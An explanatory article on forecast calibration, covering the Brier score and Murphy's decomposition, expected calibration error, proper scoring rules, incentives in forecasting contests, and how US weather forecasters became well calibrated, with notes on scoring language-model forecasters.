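# What made weather and tournament forecasters well calibrated, and whether it works for AI forecasters

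## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance on 100 days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 30 of them, and calibrated overall if the frequency of rain also matches every other probability the forecaster uses. Weather services call this property reliability.

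Most experts who give probabilities for future events do badly by this measure. Weather forecasters in the United States do well, and so do the best entrants in forecasting tournaments, where people give probabilities for many political and economic questions and the organisers score them as the answers come in. In recent years researchers have asked language models, AI systems that produce text, for similar probabilities, and have started to train them with scores that weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. Testing whether the methods that worked on people also work on these models requires measuring calibration properly, which is easy to get wrong.

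Measuring calibration requires a precise definition of the event being forecast. According to the US National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, a 30% chance of showers means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at a particular point over a stated period. Rain at that point doesn't make the forecast wrong, since rain should follow such forecasts three times in ten, so calibration can only be judged over a record of many forecasts.

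### Accuracy, resolution and confidence

Calibration is different from being usually right, which is the everyday idea of a good forecaster. Meteorologists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research give an invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts in which 82 "rain" forecasts and 222 "no rain" forecasts come true, so the forecaster is right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. But 260 of those days are dry, so someone who said "no rain" every morning would have been right 71% of the time. For a rare event such as a tornado, always forecasting "no tornado" would be right nearly every day. Percent correct also treats forecasts of 55% and 95% as the same "yes".

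Bickel, Floehr and Kim point out in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, a check of US rain forecasts, that a forecaster can be well calibrated by always stating the base rate, the long-run frequency of rain for the place and season. Such a forecaster never distinguishes a threatening day from a clear one, and so lacks resolution. Resolution is how far the outcome frequencies at the different probability levels lie from the base rate. If it rains on 20% of the days in one group and 80% of the days in another, the forecaster who sorted them has resolution, even if the stated probabilities were wrong.

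A confident forecaster often states probabilities far from the base rate, close to 0% or 100%. Confidence, which meteorologists also call sharpness, depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before any outcomes are known. Confidence that isn't matched by resolution is overconfidence.

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis, with one point for each probability level. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the forecaster said. An overconfident forecaster's points form a line that is too flat, above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end. A completely flat line means the forecasts have no resolution. A small bar chart in the corner usually gives the number of forecasts at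 each level, which shows how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early version of such a diagram as a table, based on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was 0–19%, 10% when it was 20–39%, 29% when it was 40–59%, 40% when it was 60–79%, and 50% when it was 80% or higher. The forecasts separated wetter occasions from drier ones, but the highest forecasts overstated the chance of rain. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

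Much larger forecasting operations can also rank cases correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) examined official US outlooks that gave the chance of a warm, normal or cold month or season, and likewise for rainfall. "Normal" meant the climate of 1961–90, and the forecasters had not allowed for 1995–98 being warmer and wetter than that. Their probabilities were too low for warmth and too high for cold at every lead time. Yet the observed frequency of warm periods rose steadily with the stated probability, so the forecasters could tell which periods were more likely to be warm.

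### The Brier score and its three parts

Brier's paper is better known for its score. For events that either happen or don't, the modern form is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the stated probability, and $y_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and forecasters score best on average by stating what they believe. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles the score, so his version runs from 0 to 2. The difference between the two versions still causes confusion. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on questions that often have more than two possible answers and uses the sum over all answers. On one of its test sets, spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771, which would be very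 poor on the 0-to-1 scale.

A single score can't tell a forecaster what went wrong. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three terms:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability term}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

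The forecaster uses the probability $P_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, the event happens on a fraction $\bar{y}_k$ of them, and $\bar{y}$ is the base rate. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which the forecaster can't control, and it peaks at 0.25 when the event happens half the time.

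Three forecasters give the chance of rain for the same 100 days, half of which turn out wet. Forecaster A says 20% on 50 days, 10 of them wet, and 80% on the other 50, 40 of them wet. After a 20% forecast, a dry day adds 0.04 to A's total and a wet day adds 0.64, so those 50 days add 8. The 80% days also add 8, and dividing the total of 16 by 100 days gives a score of 0.16. Forecaster B says 50% every day. Forecaster C splits the days into the same two groups as A but says 5% and 95% instead of 20% and 80%.

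| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 5% and 95% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

B is perfectly calibrated but useless. C knows as much as A, but exaggerating adds 0.0225 to its Brier score, the square of the 15-point gap between what C said and what happened. C still scores comfortably better than B, so a better Brier score does not prove better calibration. This matters whenever someone ranks forecasters, human or machine, by that score alone.

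The split can also show that a forecaster with a poor score is able to tell wetter days from drier ones. Suppose a forecaster sorts the days like A but swaps the labels, saying 80% on the drier days and 20% on the wetter ones. Resolution stays at 0.09, but the reliability term rises to 0.36 and the score is 0.52, about twice as bad as B's. Anyone who noticed the mistake could recover A's forecasts by swapping the labels back.

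Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the three terms with almost no algebra by recalibrating the forecasts, which means replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed at that level. Reliability is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones. Resolution is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts. Uncertainty is the base-rate forecaster's score. In the example, recalibrating C produces A, and B is the base-rate forecaster, so C's reliability term is 0.1825 − 0.16 = 0.0225 and its resolution is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

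This makes calibration the easier half of the problem. A statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, but it cannot improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert note in a short guide to the two terms. Given a long enough record, it is simple to relabel C's 5% days as 20% days, but doing so won't show which 10 of those 50 days will be wet.

The formula assumes that the forecaster uses a limited set of numbers, such as multiples of ten percent. If every forecast is a different number, each level contains a single day and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. The recalibrated forecasts then match the outcomes exactly, so the formula gives the forecaster perfect resolution and counts the entire Brier score as miscalibration. To avoid this, people usually group nearby forecasts into bins. Siegert explains that Murphy's terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score, because averaging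 the forecasts within a bin changes them slightly.

### How many forecasts it takes

A's record came out suspiciously neat. Even if each 20% day really has a 20% chance of rain, 50 such days will seldom contain exactly 10 wet ones. When the days are independent, the observed frequency in a bin of $n$ forecasts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ = 0.2 and $n$ = 50, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so an observed frequency between roughly 9% and 31% is consistent with perfect calibration. With only 10 days in the bin, the standard error is nearly 13 points, and about one in nine perfectly calibrated forecasters would see no rain.

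Fifty days are enough to show that C is miscalibrated. If the true chance were 5%, the standard error would be 3 points, so the observed 20% is almost five standard errors away. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If a forecaster says 15% when the true chance is 20%, the gap is less than one standard error after 50 days, and it takes about 200 forecasts of 15% for it to reach two.

Bickel and colleagues use the formula as a test. They draw a band of 2.576 standard errors on each side of the diagonal, and a calibrated forecaster's point should fall outside it only 1% of the time. They drop any probability level with fewer than 40 forecasts. With almost 13 million rain forecasts in their data, the test can also be too sensitive. For 25,000 forecasts of 30%, the band extends less than one point either way, so the test can flag errors too small to affect whether anyone carries an umbrella.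 They also warn that the test treats forecasts as independent, which real ones aren't. A storm that soaks one town often soaks the next, and 20 questions about one election may all depend on the same result. The band should therefore be wider than the formula gives, though nobody knows by how much.

Pooling forecasts made under different conditions can hide miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on equal numbers of summer and winter days, and it rains on 20% of the summer days and 40% of the winter days. The pooled record looks perfect. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research recommends splitting such records by season or region, as long as each part has enough forecasts to give trustworthy results. That is hard to do with a few hundred forecasts in total.

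### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers usually reduce the reliability diagram to one number, the expected calibration error or ECE. Sort the forecasts into bins, take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the forecasts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

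*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins, a common choice. With ten bins, A and B both have an ECE of 0 and C has an ECE of 0.15, so C's probabilities are off by 15 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't measure resolution, so a model could get a perfect score by always predicting the base rate.

Unlike the Brier score, which needs no bins, ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a wide bin. If all of C's forecasts are in one bin, the average forecast is 50%, it rained on 50% of the days, and the ECE is 0. If that bin is split in the middle, the ECE is 0.15.

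Narrow bins have the opposite fault and tend to make the ECE too large. Each contains few forecasts, so its observed frequency can differ widely from the forecast probability by chance. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.10 from chance alone. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated version of an image classifier, drawing 200 predictions in each of a million runs. With 15 bins of equal width, the ECE was systematically too large. Their estimates were more accurate when each bin held the same number of predictions.

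*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) works out how fine the bins can be when a version of ECE is used to test forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as temperature. In its example, the miscalibration swings back and forth 50 times across the range, and the tester has 5,000 forecasts. A few wide bins hide the swings, while more than about 300 bins add enough noise to push the test's error rate above the limit Kipnis set. He recommends the finest bins that still leave the test enough power, which depends on the number of forecasts and the size of the error to be detected. It is therefore nearly impossible to interpret an ECE without knowing its bins and sample size.

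### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model makes a forecast by generating text. Turtel and colleagues give the model a question, the forecast date, the rules for settling the question and summaries of news articles published by that date. One question, dated December 3, 2025, asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026, and comes with ten summaries of reports on the peace talks. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number between 0 and 1, which a program extracts. Word choice is partly random, so the same input can produce different reasoning and a different number each time, and Turtel and colleagues collect five answers per question. In other systems the model gathers its own evidence. Ye and colleagues' system searches a news archive cut off at the forecast date, opens articles and runs short calculations before giving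 a forecast. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that many systems still have the model read all the evidence together and name the final probability. In *LEAP*, the model instead judges likelihoods, and a fixed formula combines them with a starting probability.

Once a model has given a probability, it can be scored the same way as a rain forecast. On 965 questions, Turtel and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.110 for a model before any training in forecasting, and 0.043 for the best calibrated of the versions they trained. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 965 questions once each, with its answers spread evenly over the ten bins, would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. The untrained model's 0.110 is well above that, but some of the trained model's 0.043 is probably noise.

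## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Once forecasters know the scoring formula, they can change their forecasts to suit it. Suppose a weather office counts how many days each forecaster gets right. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain does best by saying "no rain" on every such day, although it will rain on three in ten of them. If the office counts only the rainy days that a forecaster missed, the safe choice is to forecast rain every day.

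Brier complained in 1950 that scores like these left forecasters to either ignore the score or choose their forecasts to suit it, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". Working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed, and he thought this was possible if they gave probabilities.

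A score with this property is now called a proper scoring rule. No forecast has a better expected score under such a rule than the probability the forecaster believes, and if the rule is strictly proper, every other forecast has a worse one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the name to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

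### Why the Brier and log scores are proper

Let $p$ be the probability the forecaster believes and $q$ the one they state. They expect the event with probability $p$, which would give a squared error of $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise the squared error is $q^2$. Their expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the same whatever the forecaster says. Only $(q-p)^2$ depends on the forecast, and it is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Since a lower score is better, the forecaster should state $p$.

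The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. Its expected value is $p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and the slope of this with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is positive when $q$ is below $p$ and negative when $q$ is above it, so the expected score peaks at $q = p$.

Scores that look just as reasonable can fail this test. One example is the absolute error, which is the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring. The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%. The log score has its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

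| Stated probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Log penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that forecasters who believe an event is more than 50% likely minimize their expected absolute error by forecasting 100%, while those who believe it is less than 50% likely do so by forecasting 0%. An office that paid its forecasters by absolute error would therefore reward them for hiding their uncertainty.

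*Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system* (1986), a note on scoring rain forecasts, starts from a question its author was once asked, "Why square anything?" Buja and colleagues' algebra shows that squaring is the only power of the gap between forecast and outcome that rewards honest probabilities. Cubing the gap has the opposite effect from the absolute error and rewards forecasts that are too close to 50%. A forecaster who believes 70% would do best by saying about 60%.

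Counting correct yes-or-no forecasts, with 50% as the cutoff, is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by lying, but they have no reason to be precise, because the rule treats all probabilities above 50% alike.

Even a strictly proper score can stop rewarding honest probabilities if it is rescaled. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference such as the base rate, divided by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper. Suppose a forecaster is scored on a single forecast and the base rate of rain is 20%. The reference forecast then has a squared error of 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't. The skill score divides the forecaster's own squared error by one of these numbers, so an error on a dry day is penalized 16 times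 as heavily as the same error on a wet one. A forecaster who believes rain is 50% likely therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting about 6%. The incentive to misreport fades as the record grows, because the divisor becomes an average over many days and a single outcome barely changes it.

### Where each rule penalises errors most

Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, and they differ in where on the probability scale they penalize errors most. Buja and colleagues explain the difference through the decisions people make with a forecast. A farmer might cover her crops whenever the chance of frost is above 10%, because covering them is cheap, while a builder might stop work only when it is above 60%. If the forecaster believes the chance is 5% but says 30%, the farmer covers her crops for no good reason and the builder isn't affected. A proper score adds up the losses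 of people with every possible threshold, and the choice of rule sets the weight of each threshold. An honest probability leads all of these people to the best decision given what the forecaster believes, so no choice of weights can make a false one better.

If $w(t)$ is the weight on threshold $t$, stating $q$ instead of $p$ has an expected cost of

$$\int_p^q (t-p)\,w(t)\,dt$$

The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. The log score's weight is $1/(t(1-t))$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 0 or 1. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$, and its weight is $(t^2+(1-t)^2)^{-3/2}$, which is largest in the middle. Buja and colleagues also introduced the beta family, whose weights are $t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Other values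 let the user choose where to concentrate the weight. Turtel and colleagues used two of these rules, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), along with others to train language models.

The next table shows how much a small error costs at different points on the scale, compared with the same error at 50%.

| Rule | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
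| Spherical | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.4 | 12 | 1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Beta(8,8) | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The Beta(8,8) scoring rule is strictly proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. But the advantage of honesty can be tiny, and under Beta(8,8) a forecast of 1% scores almost the same as a forecast of 5%.

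The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, 0.1% or 0%, the log penalty is 4.6, 6.9 or infinity, while the Brier penalty is 0.98, 0.998 or 1. Under the log score, a forecaster who is once certain and wrong has an infinite average penalty from then on. Which score is better depends on how the forecasts are used. An insurer who prices a flood policy at 0.1% when the true chance is 1% will charge too little to cover its expected claims, but the same error wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

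The choice of scoring rule can change how real forecasters rank. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers used several rules to rank ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions on a public website for forecasting world events. The correlation between the Brier ranking and the log ranking was only 0.15. One person came third by the Brier score and last by the log score, because they often gave extreme probabilities and some of those were wrong. Seven of the ten would have got a better log score by answering 50% every time. With 21 questions, a lot of any ranking is luck, and one confident mistake can decide a person's place in the log ranking, so the rankings may well agree better in larger samples. Earlier researchers usually found that the popular rules gave similar rankings.

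Even with unlimited data, the Brier score and the log penalty would sometimes rank forecasters differently. Take forecaster A from the earlier example, who says 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half, and sees rain at those rates. Forecaster D is certain, and correct, on 32 days out of 100 and says 50% on the other 68, half of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. A has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.17, but D has the better log penalty, 0.47 against 0.50. The rankings differ because A and D know different things, and the two rules weight that knowledge differently.

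Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper rule. Bounded rules include the Brier and spherical scores but not the log score. Comparisons of how well forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones can depend on the rule, and the paper gives two perfectly calibrated forecasters whom the Brier and spherical scores rank differently. So it is fairly safe to discuss calibration without naming the rule, but a claim that one forecaster is better than another may need to name it.

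### Honesty without knowledge

A proper score only encourages forecasters to report what they already believe. Someone who believes rain is 95% likely on days when it rains 80% of the time will say 95%, because they expect that answer to score best. Their score will suffer, but they can't tell from the score alone that overconfidence is the cause.

The penalty is also hard to notice. If the true chance of rain is 70% and the forecaster says 80%, the mistake adds 0.01 to their expected Brier score. An honest forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so one day's luck affects the score far more than the mistake does. It would take about 340 such forecasts before the average penalty for saying 80% instead of 70% was two standard errors above zero.

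The score does show well how much skill a forecaster has. Brier gave an example of ten actual forecasts from a period when it rained three times. On the modern 0-to-1 scale, the forecaster scored about 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and saying 0% every time would have scored 0.30 despite being "right" on seven of the ten days. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". Some of his colleagues disliked the method at first, which he attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with much confidence.

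### Why calibration alone is a bad target

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against scoring forecasters directly on calibration. He pointed out that a calibration score is improper over a short record, because it rewards forecasters for lumping unlike cases together and stating the overall frequency, which is easier to predict.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that Monday will be wet and 90% sure that Tuesday will be dry, and that the two days are independent. If she honestly gives the chances of rain as 90% and 10%, each forecast is alone at its probability level, and the expected reliability term is 0.09. If she says 50% for both days, there is an 82% chance that exactly one is wet, which would look like perfect calibration. Her expected reliability term falls to 0.045, even though she has discarded nearly everything she knew.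 Her expected Brier score, however, worsens from 0.09 to 0.25.

A longer record removes that temptation, but Seidenfeld had another reason for thinking that long-run calibration was useless as a test. A forecaster who has consistent probabilities and learns each outcome before making the next forecast must already be almost certain of being calibrated in the long run. Two such forecasters can disagree every day and each still be almost certain of their own calibration, so expecting to be calibrated gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

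Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration without knowing anything about the events. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain only when the stated chance of rain is below 50%, so the forecasts will be poorly calibrated. But if the forecaster randomises and the opponent can't see the result of the draw before picking the weather, the forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as they like.

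A simple version of the method uses only the forecaster's past record and no information about tomorrow's weather. Suppose it has rained on 45% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 42% of the days with a 50% forecast. The 40% forecasts have been too low and the 50% forecasts too high, so the forecaster picks one of the two at random for tomorrow. Rain would improve the record at 50% and worsen it at 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. If the two are chosen with the right probabilities, the expected effects roughly cancel whether or not it rains. There is always a suitable level or neighbouring pair to use, because a 0% forecast can never be too high and a 100% forecast can never be too low.

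A good reliability diagram is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score, which nobody can drive to zero by such tricks. They also show that forecasters can recalibrate while still making forecasts, by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when they made the same forecast. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by the full original calibration error, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. The new forecasts may still be miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart use a second, randomised method to guarantee calibration as well, without losing what the original forecaster knew.

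### Contests that pay only the winners

The proofs above assume that forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest they want to beat the other entrants, and a different forecast can give them a better chance of doing that.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which two people forecast one event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first believes the event is 80% likely and the second believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

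In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict the games of the US college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020) raises the same concern about prizes for the top few on forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. One winner's account doesn't show how common this strategy is, and most entrants probably don't go to this much trouble. But honest entrants with unusually extreme views get the same advantage, so the top of a leaderboard will tend to contain a larger share of overconfident people than the whole field.

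Some exaggeration may be useful to organisers who only want the average of all the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that some other methods of combining forecasts are more accurate in practice than simple averaging, and can use honest reports.

No contest that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes can be strictly truthful, as Witkowski and colleagues prove. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some changes to a forecast must leave the entrant's chances untouched. Their remedy is a lottery in which the scores set the odds. With $n$ entrants, where $S_i$ is one minus the entrant's squared error and $\bar{S}_{-i}$ is the average of the same quantity for everyone else, the chance of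 winning is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(S_i - \bar{S}_{-i}\right)$$

An entrant can't affect the other entrants' scores, so she can improve her chance of winning only by improving her own expected score. Under the Brier score, the best way to do that is to report the probability she believes. In the two-person example, the entrant who believes 80% now has, by her own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

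As those two numbers show, the lottery encourages honest forecasts but is nearly a coin toss. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but only slowly. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, report that the number of events needed rises in proportion to $n \log n$, compared with $\log n$ for choosing the best score when everyone is honest. They know of no meaningful competition that has used either the lotteries or a later method that needs fewer events but also adds randomness. Organisers don't want to tell the person with the best score that someone else won the draw.

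Srinivasan and colleagues propose to reduce the luck instead. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, an entrant who said 6% ordinarily scores much worse than one who said 40%. *WOMAC* compares each entrant with a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, which it chooses by how well such combinations matched the outcomes of the other questions. If that combination is 4%, the entrant who said 6% scores well. On real forecasting data, scores of this kind predicted people's performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. It is less clear whether entrants could still gain by exaggerating. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how beliefs vary, honesty can be an equilibrium when the contest scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but a crowd's estimate only approximates those probabilities.

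## How weather forecasters became calibrated

In the record Brier published in 1950, it rained after only half of the forecasts that gave a chance of 80% or more. By the early 1970s, forecasters in US government weather offices were giving chances of rain that closely matched how often it rained. Between those dates, forecasters went from stating probabilities in local experiments to stating them routinely.

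### A national routine

The Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster in Hartford, Connecticut, began telling the public the chance of rain in 1955. The US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, was doing the same in Los Angeles by 1956 and San Francisco by 1957, according to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975). The Bureau extended the practice nationwide in 1965. Some forecasters and some of the public resisted at first.

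*Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes the work in four of the service's offices. Each forecaster covered three 12-hour periods, which were "tonight", "tomorrow" and "tomorrow night" for the day shift and "today", "tonight" and "tomorrow" for the midnight shift. The forecaster went through the available information in an order that varied with the person and the weather. By the early 1970s this information included a guidance forecast, a probability of rain that a computer calculated from a model of the atmosphere and past weather records. The forecaster then chose a probability. In an experiment at the St. Louis office, the choices were 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, the multiples of ten from 20% to 90%, and 100%. When the period ended, the official rain gauge showed whether at least 0.01 inch had fallen.

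This routine builds the record that calibration requires. An office that makes six forecasts a day for one city makes more than 2,000 a year, and it learns each outcome within about a day and a half. Forecasters have only 13 numbers to choose from, so they use each one often enough to check it against outcomes. The service did check its forecasts, and in 1967 L. A. Hughes, a meteorologist in its Central Region, wrote a memorandum on improving rain forecasts with the region's "verification printout". *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) cites the memorandum. A later review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, calls the field unique for its large sets of probability forecasts that people have evaluated in detail.

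It is harder to say which part of the routine helped most. Because the programme was nationwide, there were no similar offices without it to compare against, so the effects of the clearly defined event, quick outcomes, practice and scoring can't be separated. Laboratory studies of feedback can separate some of them.

### What the number meant

The definition of the event was precise on paper, but many forecasters had something else in mind. Officially, the forecast was the chance of measurable rain at a point, averaged over all the points in the forecast area. Suppose a storm is certain to soak the western half of a city and certain to miss the eastern half. The average chance at a point is 50%, although the chance of rain somewhere in the city is 100%. In general,

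$$\bar{p} = a \times c$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average chance at a point, $a$ is the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and $c$ is the share of the area that forecasters expect to get wet if there is any rain at all. If $a$ is 80% and $c$ is one half, the official forecast is 40%.

In 1972 Murphy and Winkler sent a questionnaire to the service's forecasters and got back 689 of 1,015 copies. Only 40.1% of those who answered preferred the official definition. Another 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which would give numbers that were too high for the official gauge. A further 14.5% preferred the expected share of the whole area that would get wet, a different idea that always gives the same number as the official definition. Forecasters may not have used the definition they preferred, but they also said that they sometimes worked from definitions other than the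 official one.

About half of the forecasters also said that how they thought the public read the forecasts affected what they issued. Murphy and Winkler found that this pushed some of them towards a plain "rain" or "no rain" and others towards the base rate. Either change makes the forecast differ from what the forecaster believes, which a proper scoring rule penalizes. The survey didn't measure how large the changes were. They can't have been very large or very common in the offices whose forecasts were well calibrated, unless the two kinds cancelled out.

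### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Winkler and Murphy compared the official kind of forecast with less familiar ones at the St. Louis office. From November 1972 to March 1973, 14 forecasters produced 771 sets of forecasts. Each set contained the average chance of rain at a point, the chance at each of five rain gauges, the chance of rain somewhere in a network of 20 gauges, and the share of the gauges that would record rain. The forecasters had a map of the network, and the response sheets repeated the definitions.

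The forecasts for points were very good. Rain fell at the average gauge in 22.7% of the periods, and the average forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of that. At the five particular gauges, the average forecast was off by about one percentage point. When Winkler and Murphy plotted the forecasts against the outcomes, the low probabilities were slightly too high and the high ones slightly too low. This mild underconfidence, which earlier studies of weather forecasters had also found, is the opposite of the error in Brier's table.

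The forecasts of rain somewhere in the network were much worse. They averaged 24.0%, but it rained somewhere in 33.2% of the periods. In 59 of the 771 sets, the forecaster gave a lower chance of rain somewhere in the area than at one of the gauges inside it, which cannot be right. In three quarters of the sets, the forecaster gave the same number for all eight questions.

The same forecasters, looking at the same weather, were therefore calibrated on one question but not on a similar one. The most likely reason is that point forecasts were part of their job and could be checked against a gauge, while area forecasts were not part of their job. The result also suggests that a forecaster's record of good calibration applies only to the type of question it was based on. The experiment was an easy test in one respect, because St. Louis has no mountains and winter rain tends to be widespread. All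 five gauges agreed in 87.5% of the periods, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the forecasters could distinguish a wetter suburb from a drier one.

Temperature gave a different kind of test, because public temperature forecasts carried no probabilities at all. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, worked with four forecasters at the Denver office who had been forecasting for an average of 26 years. Two of them gave ranges for the coming high or low by making a series of even-odds judgments:

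- They named a middle temperature, which the real one was equally likely to be above or below.
- They split the part below it into two equally likely ranges, then split the lower of these again.
- They did the same above the middle.

The cuts marked out one range with a 50% chance of containing the real temperature and a wider one with a 75% chance. Of 132 temperatures, 45.5% fell inside the 50% ranges and 73.5% inside the 75% ranges, about as close as one could hope for with so few forecasts. The ranges were also narrow enough to be useful, averaging 6.2°F and 11.7°F wide. Ranges based only on the previous five years' temperatures for the same month would have been more than twice as wide.

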